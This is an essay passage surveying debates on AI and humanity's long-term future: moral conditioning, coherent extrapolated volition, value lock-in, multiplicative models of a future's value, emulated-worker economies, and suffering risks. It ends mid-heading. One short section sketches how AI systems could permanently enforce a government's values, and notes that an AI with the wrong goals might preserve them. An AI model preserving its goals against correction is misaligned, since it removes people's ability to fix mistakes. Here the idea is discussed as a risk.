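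Teachers have always shaped their pupils, but Lewis thought the good ones obeyed the same morality they taught. He compared them to grown birds teaching young birds to fly. A Roman father who believes it is noble to die for one's country teaches his son what he takes to be the truth. If he doesn't believe it, and teaches it only because his son's belief is useful to him, he is more like a poultry-keeper, who handles birds for purposes they know nothing about. The conditioners would treat everybody this way. They would see conscience as something they manufacture, so they could hardly use it to decide which kind to make. Lewis concluded that they would have only their impulses to guide them, and would probably end up serving their own pleasure.

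In his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the book's scenario seriously, because advanced AI might allow people now alive to fix the values of the future. Even a worldwide vote would include very few people compared with the number it affected. But he thinks Lewis argues badly, because the claim that we are all tyrants unless objective morality exists is not evidence that it exists.

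Carlsmith also finds Lewis's idea of tyranny too broad. By Lewis's reasoning, if there is no Tao, every parent is a tyrant. Parents who teach a small child to share are partly deciding who she will be, because she has few settled values for them to respect, but this does not make them tyrants.

Lewis also overlooks the difference between changing a person and choosing which person will exist. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about paperclips. You divert it to a button that creates Bob, who loves joy and is glad to be alive. You have chosen Bob's values, in a sense, but you have not enslaved him. He can think for as long as he likes and then do what he wants. Breaking into Alice's house while she sleeps and rewriting her brain would be very different.

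The conditioners also do not have to fall back on impulse. If they wondered whether to make everyone love cruelty instead of joy, they could answer that they love joy and do not want a cruel world. Lewis anticipated this kind of answer and objected that people cannot use their sense of duty to decide whether to keep that sense of duty. Carlsmith replies that people have to judge with the values they have, and that doing so is not confused.

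This seems right, but it is reassuring only if the conditioners have decent values. Carlsmith gives the example of a dictator who fills the future with copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. This still looks like tyranny, even though he rewrites nobody and every copy is glad to exist. The woman sweeping her courtyard could also be living under tyranny, even if the engineers had designed her from scratch.

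Carlsmith thinks it matters whether people consent to an influence and how it works on them. He is happy for others to try to change his mind with thought experiments, but very unhappy at the idea of them adjusting his neurons directly. He adds that AI developers cannot claim simply to be creating Bob, because their current methods repeatedly alter a system that may already have its own goals, which is closer to rewriting Alice.

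### What counts as humanity's "potential"

Some critics think that longtermists have already chosen the future's morality and hidden the choice. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls the effective altruism movement, to which many longtermists belong, a Trojan horse for transhumanism. She says that the transhumanist James Hughes advised his allies in 2002 to win support by stressing safety and fairness. On her account, the transhumanist movement, which had celebrated new technologies, then presented itself as protecting humanity from them while still hoping to see them built.

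Her main evidence is a 2003 paper in which Bostrom calculated that colonising the nearby galaxies one second sooner could bring about more than $10^{29}$ extra lives. He defined an existential risk as one that might destroy intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under that definition, never inventing the technologies could count as a catastrophe, just as dying from them would. Torres makes the same complaint about the word "potential".

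A people might decide, after centuries of thought, to stay mortal and remain on Earth, and then live peacefully until the sun makes the planet uninhabitable. If their potential included posthuman lives among the stars, they would have suffered one of the worst disasters possible without any of them noticing. Whether you accept this depends on how much better you think posthuman lives would be, which is the point in dispute.

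The critics are right that "potential" implies a value judgment, but so does the claim that these people lost nothing. Gleiberman's history does not settle the matter, since people can find a sound argument for something they already wanted.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, partly answers the criticism. He says we should assume we have "almost no idea" what the best feasible futures look like, and that it would be a great mistake to commit to one vision now. He would aim for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society could find its own way to a very good future. Yet he also suggests that the gap between today's world and a common-sense utopia, where our worst problems are gone, may be much smaller than the gap between that utopia and the best future we could reach. Someone who thinks a good human life is about as good as life can be would disagree, so even this cautious approach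 is not neutral.

### Could a good future look alien?

Some of the people who most fear superintelligent AI expect the best possible future to look unrecognisably alien, and they welcome that. They hope that our values will mature, that we will make friends with sentient machines whose joys differ from ours, and that our descendants will want things that baffle us, as children have always baffled their parents. But they think that careless development of AI would probably lead to a strange and worthless universe, and that keeping human intelligence at its present level for ever would also waste most of the future's potential.

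Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* compares us to the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to maximise glorious deaths in battle if they had built one. We are fortunate that they could not, and our descendants may feel the same about us. This is a good answer to anybody who insists that the future must look right to people now. But it gives no way of telling good strange futures from bad ones, since an ancient Greek might have found both our world and a world of paperclips pointless.

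### Extrapolated volition, step by step

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a procedure for this. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. A helpful friend who knew this would not just hand over box A. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligent AI to help humanity in the same spirit, roughly as follows.

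1. Start from what people now alive want, and give the AI's programmers no more say than anyone else.
2. Work out what those people would want if they knew more, as Fred would want box B.
3. Work out what they would want if they could think faster and consider more arguments.
4. Take account of the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, then murdering Steve is no part of Fred's extrapolated wish.
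5. Let these imagined people influence one another, because nobody's values develop alone in a padded cell.
6. Act where their wishes agree, and otherwise leave matters open. In Arbital's example, nearly everybody would want the AI to stop a paperclipper from destroying them, but they would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should leave the pizza alone.
7. Ask whether these people would approve of the procedure itself, and change or abandon it if they would not.

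Yudkowsky named three ways an extrapolation of a person's wishes might be unreliable. "Spread" means the extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, "muddle" means they contradict one another, and "distance" is how hard they would be to explain to the person as she is now. She would readily agree with wishes at a short distance but find those at a long distance incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky thought that as our future selves become more remote from us, their commands should lose much more weight than their warnings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for no reason we can grasp. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. By this rule, an AI should not act on an argument for turning people into utilitronium if no living person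 could follow it, but it should listen to an equally baffling argument against doing so. The rule was tentative, and two days later he was inclined to move it out of the core of his proposal.

The procedure has difficulties that better engineering might not remove. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random pattern in a mathematical game would eventually die out. Besides helping the hunter-gatherer become chief, education might give him the scientist's interests, or a monk's, depending on who taught him. There may be no fact about which of these he really wanted all along.

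Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar point about reflection in general. People have to decide how much to trust their intuitions, how much to value simplicity in a theory and how far they are willing to move from their present views. If there is no objective truth for them to converge on, people who decide differently will probably reach different conclusions. If there is an objective truth, most of them may find it too weird to want to act on. You may suspect, for instance, that after countless years of reflection you would no longer think your partner deserved special treatment from you, but you would probably still want to give it.

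Yudkowsky proposed that the AI stop safely instead of guessing if people's extrapolated wishes turned out to be too chaotic. Arbital's later account describes his proposal as far too difficult for the first superintelligent AI. For now, the scheme is more useful as a description of what we should want from a wise adviser than as a practical plan.

### Hedging between theories

One way to choose between futures without knowing which theory is true is to multiply each theory's score for a future by the probability that the theory is right, and add the results. With the invented scores above and equal confidence in all three theories, uniform bliss averages 43, the edited civilisation 60 and rich lives with hardship 70.

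This result depends on capping every theory's scores at 100. A hedonist might object that engineered bliss would be a hundred times better than that, and score it at 10,000. Bliss would then win even for someone who was 99% sure that hedonism was false, because a 1% chance of 10,000 points is worth 100 points, which is more than either of the other futures can average. Hedging in this way can let the theory with the largest scores determine the choice.

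A commenter on Alexander's essay suggests a more cautious method, which is to adjust the theories' scales until they roughly agree about ordinary cases and then pick the option whose lowest score is highest. The lowest scores in the table are 10 for bliss, 60 for rich lives and 30 for the edited civilisation, so rich lives win again, however high the hedonist's score for bliss. The drawback is that a very low score under any one theory can rule out a future, so someone has to keep implausible theories off the list.

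### Dividing the universe

People with different moralities might not need to share one future. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a common-sense utopia, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could have all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, because the majority cares little about distant galaxies and the utilitarians do not care where the wellbeing is. Some groups could also share the same resources. For example, hedonists and people who value wisdom might agree to create people who are both very happy and very wise.

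The bargain works less well between groups that both want as much as they can get. It may also fail between groups that seem very similar. Two religious communities that worship different gods have little to trade if neither sees any value in worshipping the other's god. A person who finds utilitronium abominable may object to it even in the next galaxy. A majority that felt this way could ban it, even if a minority thought it the best thing in the universe.

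Threats are a more serious weakness. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat enormous numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. Many moral views give more weight to terrible things than to good ones, so carrying out even a small share of such threats could wipe out most of the future's value. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose much of what they have to those who do.

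A 2023 note by Yudkowsky on Arbital's page, which credits the point to Thomas Cederborg, shows how badly a negotiation could go. Suppose that if talks break down, a lottery picks one person to rule everything. Suppose also that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as a good future is good. For everyone else, the expected value of letting the talks fail is

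$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01.$$

An empty universe would be worth 0, which is slightly better. So the 99% would be better off giving up the entire future in exchange for a promise that nobody will build the hell. Yudkowsky concluded that no one should start a negotiation from such a lottery.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think we should try hard to prevent threats, even if that requires large sacrifices, but they are not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. They admit that they have not studied the problem closely, and little public work on it exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. If somebody solved the problem, dividing resources would be an attractive answer to the fear of a single alien morality, because people would not all have to live under the same moral theory.

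### When strangeness is a sign of error

Moral improvements have often seemed strange beforehand. Moorhouse and MacAskill invite us to imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. He would have been baffled, but his bafflement would not be evidence about whether privacy matters. Still, history is less encouraging than it seems, because past moral change shaped our values, and we would probably have approved of it wherever it had led.

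A strange moral conclusion deserves more suspicion when it depends on extending a single principle far beyond the cases that made it plausible. The argument for utilitronium extends hedonism in this way, and people who reject hedonism have no other reason to want a universe of pure pleasure. Concern for chickens on factory farms also seems odd to many people, but utilitarianism, a belief in animal rights and ordinary dislike of cruelty can each lead to it.

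A future can be strange because of what it adds or because of what it lacks. Music would seem strange to a species that had never heard any, but the species would lose nothing by discovering it. The woman who sweeps the courtyard leads a much more familiar life than a posthuman musician would, but her life is disturbing because she has no curiosity about anything else.

Sometimes a strange future should worry us for a reason other than its strangeness. The Borg, villains in *Star Trek*, force their captives into a single collective mind, and much of the horror seems to come from the force. A shared mind that people joined willingly and could leave when they liked would be just as alien but much less frightening, and some philosophers have argued that a hivemind society could be good for its members.

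Yudkowsky's idea of distance suggests also checking whether someone could lead us to the conclusion by steps we could each follow and accept. Fred's case passes easily, because he only has to look inside the boxes. But a superintelligent adviser might be able to make a terrible future sound just as reasonable, so we would need a way to test the steps without relying on the adviser.

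## The objection that a failure could be vast and permanent

If a superintelligent adviser talked people into a terrible future, they might never get the chance to change their minds. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which can take many shapes while hot but keeps its shape, beautiful or deformed, once it cools. According to Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), this image rests on the contentious claims that society is still fairly malleable, that people can shape the values of the future, and that values start out malleable and later become rigid.

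Such a disaster could take several forms. Somebody might make a moral mistake permanent, or competition might produce a world that nobody chose. There might also be suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened on Earth.

### How values could become permanent

No one has yet fixed a society's values permanently. Stalin ruled the Soviet Union for about a quarter of a century, and three years after his death his successor denounced him. Rulers die, their heirs disagree with them, soldiers refuse orders, and foreign rivals invade.

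Advanced AI could close off all these ways out. A government that wanted its values to last could rely on AI systems, which do not age, to enforce them. The systems could store many exact copies of their goals and compare them regularly to detect and reverse any drift. They could also replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused orders. If the government ruled the whole world, no foreign rival could overthrow it.

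*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes another way an early decision could last. The first settlers of space may capture nearly all the resources that anyone will ever reach, possibly within decades if AI speeds up industry enough. If the world let the first arrivals keep what they found, a few people could end up owning most of the galaxies, and it is hard to see who could later make them give any up.

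Nobody can yet build an AI and be sure it will keep the goals its makers intended. This makes deliberate lock-in harder, but it may not make lock-in less likely, since an AI with the wrong goals might preserve them just as effectively.

### A flaw in a wonderful world

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a future with no obvious disaster could still lose most of the value it might have had. They measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles between extinction, which counts as 0, and a best feasible future, which counts as 1 and is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If you think a future is exactly as good as a coin toss between the two, you value it at 0.5. They call a future above 0.5 "mostly great" and one above 0.9 a eutopia.

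They then describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any one time, on Earth or elsewhere, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that does not harm others and choose from a wide range of cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, many futures that seem this attractive are worth less than a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction. They admit this is unintuitive, and most people would surely refuse the gamble. But someone might refuse because extinction would kill her children, which has little to do with how the two futures compare as places to live. Measuring a future's value by gambles with extinction therefore mixes how good it would be to live in with how bad extinction would be for people alive now.

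A common-sense utopia could still be seriously flawed. It might be far too small. If twice as many happy people are twice as good, a hundred billion people around one star would be only a tiny fraction as good as the population that the twenty billion galaxies within reach could support. It might treat digital minds as property, so that their lives were much worse than they could have been, even if they never suffered. If it gave them votes instead, they might multiply until they ran everything, which would be a disaster if something about human values is especially important. Or it might ban the best experiences available because they seemed unnatural, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs.

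A transhumanist could say that a world without radical enhancement had made that last mistake, and an opponent could say that a world of posthumans had lost something just as important without noticing. The possibility of hidden flaws makes it more important for both to be right, but it doesn't favour either position.

History offers some evidence that people overlook enormous wrongs. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjection of women and brutal punishment, and often even the victims did not see these as wrong. On most moral views, a catastrophe is also happening now. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases. For many religious believers, the catastrophe is that most people follow the wrong faith or none.

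This is much weaker evidence that people would keep overlooking a wrong forever. Campaigners eventually persuaded governments to abolish slavery, and they could do so because nobody had been able to lock in the slaveholders' values.

### When the factors multiply

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that one flaw could greatly reduce a future's value because that value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, rather than their sum. If a future scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on a fifth, the average is 0.73, but the product is only about 0.03.

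They illustrate this with a simple model, which they work out for five factors. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and none depends on the others. The mean of each factor is one half, so the mean value of the future is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 3\%.$$

The chance that the value $V$ exceeds half the maximum takes slightly more work. The negative logarithm of each factor follows an exponential distribution, and adding five of these gives

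$$P\left(V > \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=0}^{4}\frac{(\ln 2)^k}{k!} \approx 0.0008,$$

or about 0.08%. Half of all the futures in the model are worth less than 1% of the maximum.

A "mostly great" future is a little easier to reach, because it needs only half the value of the best feasible future, which is itself imperfect. In the model, the best feasible future is the 99.99th percentile, which scores about 0.64. A mostly great future therefore has to score at least 0.32, and about 0.6% of futures do.

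These numbers illustrate the effect of multiplication. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not offer them as a forecast, and small changes to the assumptions alter them enormously.

| Assumption | Mean value | Chance of more than half the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five independent factors, each from 0 to 1 | 3% | 0.08% |
| Ten independent factors, each from 0 to 1 | 0.1% | About 4 in a billion |
| Five factors from 0 to 1 that always have the same score | 17% | 13% |
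| Five independent factors, each from 0.8 to 1 | 59% | 86% |

The assumption that the factors are independent is especially doubtful. A society with honest debate and competent institutions would probably do better than average on most factors, and people who had learned to treat animals well might find it easier to treat digital minds well. If the factors are correlated, very good futures are much more likely than the original model implies. Very bad ones may be more likely too, since a dictator who got one thing wrong would probably get others wrong.

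The model also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. No factor can fall below 0, so the worst future it can represent has a value of 0. Allowing negative factors would not fix this, because two negative factors multiply to a positive value, so a world of both misery and oppression would count as good. Moorhouse, answering readers in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, said that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that neither of them thought such futures very unlikely.

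It is also unclear how far value multiplies. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that if someone's life is going well in every way except that she has chronic pain or severe depression, her wellbeing may be closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives. This is plausible for severe depression, which can spoil everything else. But most people who become paraplegic still find their lives worth living, as Bostrom noted, so a very low score on one factor need not cancel the value of the others.

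### How demanding value is

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if few futures come close to the best by its standards, and "easygoing" if many do. A view on which value grows in proportion to resources is very fussy. On such a view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the rest of the universe empty would achieve one twenty-billionth of the possible value.

Such a society would also have to use its resources in nearly the best way, and the best experiences may be far better than merely good ones. In one survey that Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The novelist Fyodor Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill say he was probably exaggerating, but altered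 minds might feel even greater bliss.

Views like this have the strange implication that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people will conclude that value cannot keep growing in proportion to resources. On "bounded" views, value levels off, so a common-sense utopia might already have most of the value possible, and a much wider range of futures would be close to the best.

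Moorhouse and MacAskill try to rebut this reply. If the limit applies to the whole universe, including any aliens, humanity can change the total value only slightly. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so value would again be roughly proportional to what humanity did with its resources.

If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how good and bad things are combined. One method totals them separately and applies a limit to each total. A civilisation could then fill the universe with happy people and still fail to be mostly great because it contained a single star system's worth of misery. The other method subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. This makes the view easygoing, but it implies that a future with a million galaxies of misery, a million galaxies of happiness, and one common-sense utopia around a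 single star would be mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that plausible easygoing views are rare. They are probably right that such views are hard to state without odd implications, but fussy views have them too. Someone confident that a common-sense utopia would be nearly as good as possible may reasonably trust that judgement more than any formula for adding up the value of galaxies.

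### A failure that nobody would feel

In the discussion thread, Moorhouse warns that measuring a future as a fraction of the best feasible one can make it sound barren when it isn't. Even our own world with all the harm removed might score no more than a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value. The joy, freedom and discovery in a future with that score would be real and could dwarf all the good in history so far.

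The common-sense utopia could be a failure even though everyone in it is happy by definition, which matters to anyone who fears that people in a radically altered future will be unhappy. Most of the loss would be better or additional lives that never happened, and nobody would be there to miss them. Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of extra happy people is a loss at all.

A reader in the same thread questions whether anyone should aim at eutopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare it to an island an expedition is trying to reach. The reader would rather think of society as a ship drifting through better and worse waters. Why should the crew steer for an island they will probably miss, the reader asks, when they could improve the ship and reliably reach much better waters? On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, going from 10% to 20% of the best feasible value is worth as much as going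 from 45% to 55%. So the reader's approach could do as much good as theirs, depending on how likely each is to succeed.

### Competition that nobody chose

The future could be bad even if nobody held mistaken values. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom argues against the belief that evolution tends to produce ever more valuable forms of life. Humour, play, art and friendship helped our ancestors survive and have children, partly because our ancestors used them to show possible mates and allies their qualities. If conditions changed, minds without these traits might leave more descendants.

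Bostrom gives two examples involving minds that run on computers and can be copied. In one, constant drudgery earns more than play, so minds that never stop to enjoy themselves gradually outnumber the rest. In the other, minds buy specialised programs to do one mental task after another, until the economy consists of programs trading with one another and perhaps none of them is conscious. That world could be rich and inventive without containing anybody whose life went well. Nobody would have decided to create it, because each mind would only have bought whatever kept it in business.

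Ten years earlier, in *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) had worked out how such an economy might begin. He imagines that we learn to model small parts of the brain, and so to copy a whole brain into a computer, before we understand intelligence well enough to build it from scratch. His example of such a copy, or "upload", works as a contract lawyer.

1. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life will be worth living on the wages it can earn.
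2. If wages are high enough, the copy can even borrow the money for its own computer and pay it back.
3. The copy can reason in the same way, so the copying continues for as long as wages stay above the least that she would accept.
4. Each copy competes with all the other contract lawyers. Wages fall to roughly the lowest that any such lawyer will work for, and most of the others lose their jobs.
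5. Most contract lawyers are now copies of the people who demanded least, so the values of the whole profession have changed.

The process needs only enough willing lawyers that they cannot agree among themselves to keep wages up. Hanson expects investors to speed it up by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values. He also expects workers to give up pleasures that do not make them more productive in the long run, and to see deleting a recent copy as little worse than forgetting what happened at a drunken party.

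### Would the workers be glad to be alive?

Hanson thinks they would, because selection would favour people who value life even when it is hard. He also argues that an upload who makes many poor copies has shown she prefers them to one rich copy, much as parents accept the cost of children. In his later book *The Age of Em* (2016), he adds that emulated workers, or "ems", need not suffer hunger, sickness or exhaustion. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, explains that ems could live in virtual penthouses at almost no cost, though they might have little or no leisure to enjoy them.

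In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns against assuming that an emulated worker would hate working constantly and never seeing its family again just because most of us would. He thinks it somewhat more relevant to ask how people feel while they are working now.

The weak point in Hanson's case is that the same selection produces both the workers and their opinion of their lives. An economy that keeps copying whoever agrees to be copied will be full of minds that agree, whether or not they enjoy their lives. They are like the woman whom engineers designed to want to sweep her courtyard. A preference theorist may accept that their lives go well, but a hedonist would want to know how the work feels to them.

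Alexander illustrates the difference with an em who takes a holiday every day. Each morning, her employer makes a thousand copies of her, works them for twenty-four hours and then deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of almost constant holiday and starts the day cheerful, but on any given day 99.9% of the minds in the company are working.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), asks why the owners of ems would not threaten them with the hunger, exhaustion and pain that Hanson says ems need not suffer. Hanson answers that employers today hardly ever use pain, so it probably motivates skilled workers poorly. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if an employer hurt them, which slaves cannot do, and that even Stalin's nuclear scientists worked hard partly because they feared execution. Caplan's reply seems right, and it means that the happiness of ems depends on whether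 the law treats them as people or as property.

Caplan also argues that if Hanson's picture were right, biological humans would be in danger. Hanson expects them to retire comfortably on their investments, but fast-running ems could live through thousands of years in a single human year. If that was a hundred generations, and each had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance that some generation would do so within the year is

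$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%.$$

Caplan himself does not expect this to happen, because he thinks people would mostly copy docile workers, who would pose no serious threat.

Hanson's assumption that emulated brains would come before human-level AI now looks doubtful, since AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation. His argument about wages still holds, because AI systems are even easier to copy than emulated people would be. His reassurance is harder to apply to AI. An em starts out as a human being, and we know roughly what human beings enjoy, but a worker built from scratch might enjoy nothing, or suffer in ways that nobody recognised.

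### Can good values survive competition?

In his talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith (2025) looks for ways good values might have a built-in disadvantage. He supposes that people have learned to make AI do what they intend and that nobody needs human labour any more. Even then, people who care about joy and beauty might lose to "locusts", agents that want only growth and power.

Suppose two civilisations start out equally rich. One, the locusts, reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year. The other spends a little on enjoying life and grows by 9.9%. After a thousand years, the locusts are about two and a half times as rich as their neighbours, and after ten thousand years, nearly nine thousand times as rich.

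A common reply is that the neighbours could copy the locusts' strategy. They could grow just as fast by putting off nearly all their enjoyment until there was nothing left to claim. The wait would be long but not endless, because limited resources must eventually slow growth, and those who waited would keep their share of the universe.

The reply works only if people can protect what they have claimed. If attack is much easier than defence, a civilisation that stops to enjoy itself may lose everything, however late it stops. Good people would also refuse to use some strategies, such as putting conscious workers through agony to grow slightly faster, even if the locusts used them. And a civilisation that had postponed enjoyment for thousands of years might forget that it had meant to stop, particularly if it promoted its most single-minded members.

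Bostrom's remedy in the 2004 essay is coordination by a "singleton", a single authority powerful enough to set rules for everyone. It could tax the most ruthless competitors and support minds that still valued what we value. This would probably work if the authority had good values. But it would also be best able to lock in bad ones, so reducing the danger from competition may increase the danger of a permanent mistake. A looser arrangement, in which several powers agreed on limits and could monitor each other, would be safer against tyranny but might not restrain the most ruthless competitors for long.

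### Suffering on an enormous scale

Unlike a disappointing future, which might have no victims, a future full of torment would have an enormous number of them. People who study this danger use the term "s-risks" for risks of astronomical suffering, meaning far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth.

Such suffering could be a by-product of something else. Farmers do not aim to make animals suffer, yet Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year, perhaps enough to outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. An economy that ran on digital minds could repeat the mistake with many more victims. Settlers might also take wild animals to other planets, where many could endure hunger and parasites as they do on Earth.

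Some people might cause suffering on purpose. Hanson warned in 1994 that a pirate who stole one copy of an uploaded mind could make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. He added that the torture would leave no physical trace. Today, a cruel person usually needs a victim within reach and runs some risk of discovery, but a stolen digital mind would fit on a computer in a basement. Threats could also wreck a bargain between people with different moral views.

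Ethical views differ on how much this should count against the happiness the same future might contain. Suppose a civilisation has $10^{40}$ flourishing people and $10^{30}$ people in lifelong agony. Only one person in ten billion is in agony, which averages out to fewer than one in a population the size of today's. But $10^{30}$ is more than a hundred billion billion times the number of people now alive. Classical utilitarians, who let happiness and suffering cancel out, would think this future almost perfect, while on a suffering-focused view it could be one of the worst disasters imaginable.

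The suffering-focused argument starts from the difference between trade-offs within one life and trade-offs between people. A woman may accept a painful treatment because she will also get the healthy years that follow. But if some people flourish while others are in agony, those in agony get none of the happiness that is supposed to make up for their pain. If other people's happiness cannot make up for extreme suffering, then preventing the agony matters more than creating any number of flourishing people. If it can, but only in vast amounts, preventing the agony still matters more unless the number of flourishing people is vast.

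Taken to its limit, this view implies that an empty universe would be better than a common-sense utopia in which one child had a toothache, which few people believe. A more moderate view gives special weight only to suffering so bad that the person would do anything to make it stop. Its defenders have trouble saying exactly where such suffering begins, but they don't need a precise boundary to condemn lifelong torture.

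An example from Moorhouse and MacAskill shows how much the choice between a cautious and an ambitious option can depend on the weight given to the worst outcomes. The cautious option has a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The table gives the expected value of each option on three moral views, using Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative scores for the best and worst feasible futures and scoring extinction as 0.

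| How value works | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good and bad both grow without limit | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Good and bad both level off | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Good levels off but bad does not | 0.77 | −999.3 |

The enormous negative number comes from the illustrative score of −10,000 for the worst future. Still, many people will find the last row's view of value the most natural of the three. Making a wonderful world a billion times bigger could plausibly add little value, but it is much harder to believe that a billion times more torture is hardly any worse. Anyone who agrees has a strong reason to refuse a gamble on eutopia that carries even a small risk of dystopia.

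In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill gives a more hopeful argument. People often pursue good things for their own sake but rarely pursue bad things that way, so far more agents will aim at happiness than at suffering. Those who aim at happiness will create the happiest lives they can, while suffering that is only a by-product will seldom be as intense as it could be. The happiness deliberately created with even a small share of a rich civilisation's resources might therefore outweigh a great deal of accidental suffering.

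This is a good reason for a classical utilitarian to expect more happiness than suffering. It is a weaker reason to expect little suffering, because the largest source of suffering today may be animal farming, and farm owners do not want their animals to suffer. Better technology could help by producing meat without animals and workers that cannot feel pain, though somebody would have to care enough to choose these over cheaper methods. A few people who do want others to suffer, out of cruelty or a belief that the victims deserve it, could also cause a great deal of suffering if each could run millions of stolen digital minds.

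## Whether more control over life and mind makes people happier

Many people already have far more control over their lives than their great-grandparents had. They are richer, they live longer, and some can change their moods with drugs or electrodes. Transhumanists expect such gains to continue and to make people happier, while critics expect people to get used to whatever they gain and then want something else. Economists and psychologists have collected evidence on whether such gains make people happier for fifty years, so this is the most testable part of the dispute.

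Control over circumstances is different from control over the mind. A woman who can afford to live near her office can avoid traffic, whereas a drug might stop her from minding it. Most of the research is about circumstances, especially money. Much less is known about changing the mind, which Pearce's hopes depend on almost entirely.

### Richer countries

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin observed that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans had not become lastingly happier as their country grew richer. In *The Easterlin Paradox*, Easterlin and O'Connor (2020) state the modern version of this finding: at any one time, happiness rises with income both within and between countries, but over the long run, faster-growing countries do not gain more happiness than slower-growing ones.

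Social comparison could explain both halves of the paradox. If your salary doubles and your neighbours' salaries stay the same, you enjoy being better off relative to them, but if everybody's salary doubles, your relative position doesn't change and you are no happier than before. Adaptation could also contribute, because people may come to expect whatever they have had for a few years.

The Easterlin paradox has always had critics. Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, found that happiness rose as countries' economies grew, and found no level of wealth beyond which richer countries were no happier than poorer ones.

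In *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026) analysed Gallup surveys from more than 150 countries between 2009 and 2019. The surveys ask people to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Other things equal, a person with twice the income of another stands about 0.3 steps higher. Economic growth was also associated with rising happiness over time in low-income countries, but the association was not statistically significant in high-income countries.

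O'Connor (2026), in a later defence also titled *The Easterlin Paradox*, objects that studies using yearly data mostly reflect booms and recessions. People are less happy in a recession and recover afterwards, so income and happiness are correlated even if long-run growth doesn't make people happier. He also doubts that growth reliably helps poor countries. Nigeria's income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, but its average life satisfaction fell.

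O'Connor adds that even on the largest estimate he and Easterlin obtained, an extra percentage point of growth every year would take about a century to raise average happiness by one point. That sounds tiny, but it would also make a country

$$1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$$

times as rich as it would otherwise have been. In the Gallup data, a person with 2.7 times another's income is only about 0.4 points happier. So O'Connor's figure, if it were right, would make growth more valuable than the comparison between individuals suggests. The better evidence for the paradox is that he and Easterlin found no statistically significant correlation in either the richer or the poorer countries.

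Both sides' recent results give little reason to think that further economic growth will make rich countries much happier, but other changes might. O'Connor notes that average happiness has risen for long periods in most of the countries studied, and Easterlin credited full employment and generous safety nets with raising it. Easterlin also thought people adapt less to changes in their health and family life than to changes in income. If he was right, a cure for dementia would raise happiness more than the "better stuff" that Sam Altman promises.

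### When the ladder itself gets longer

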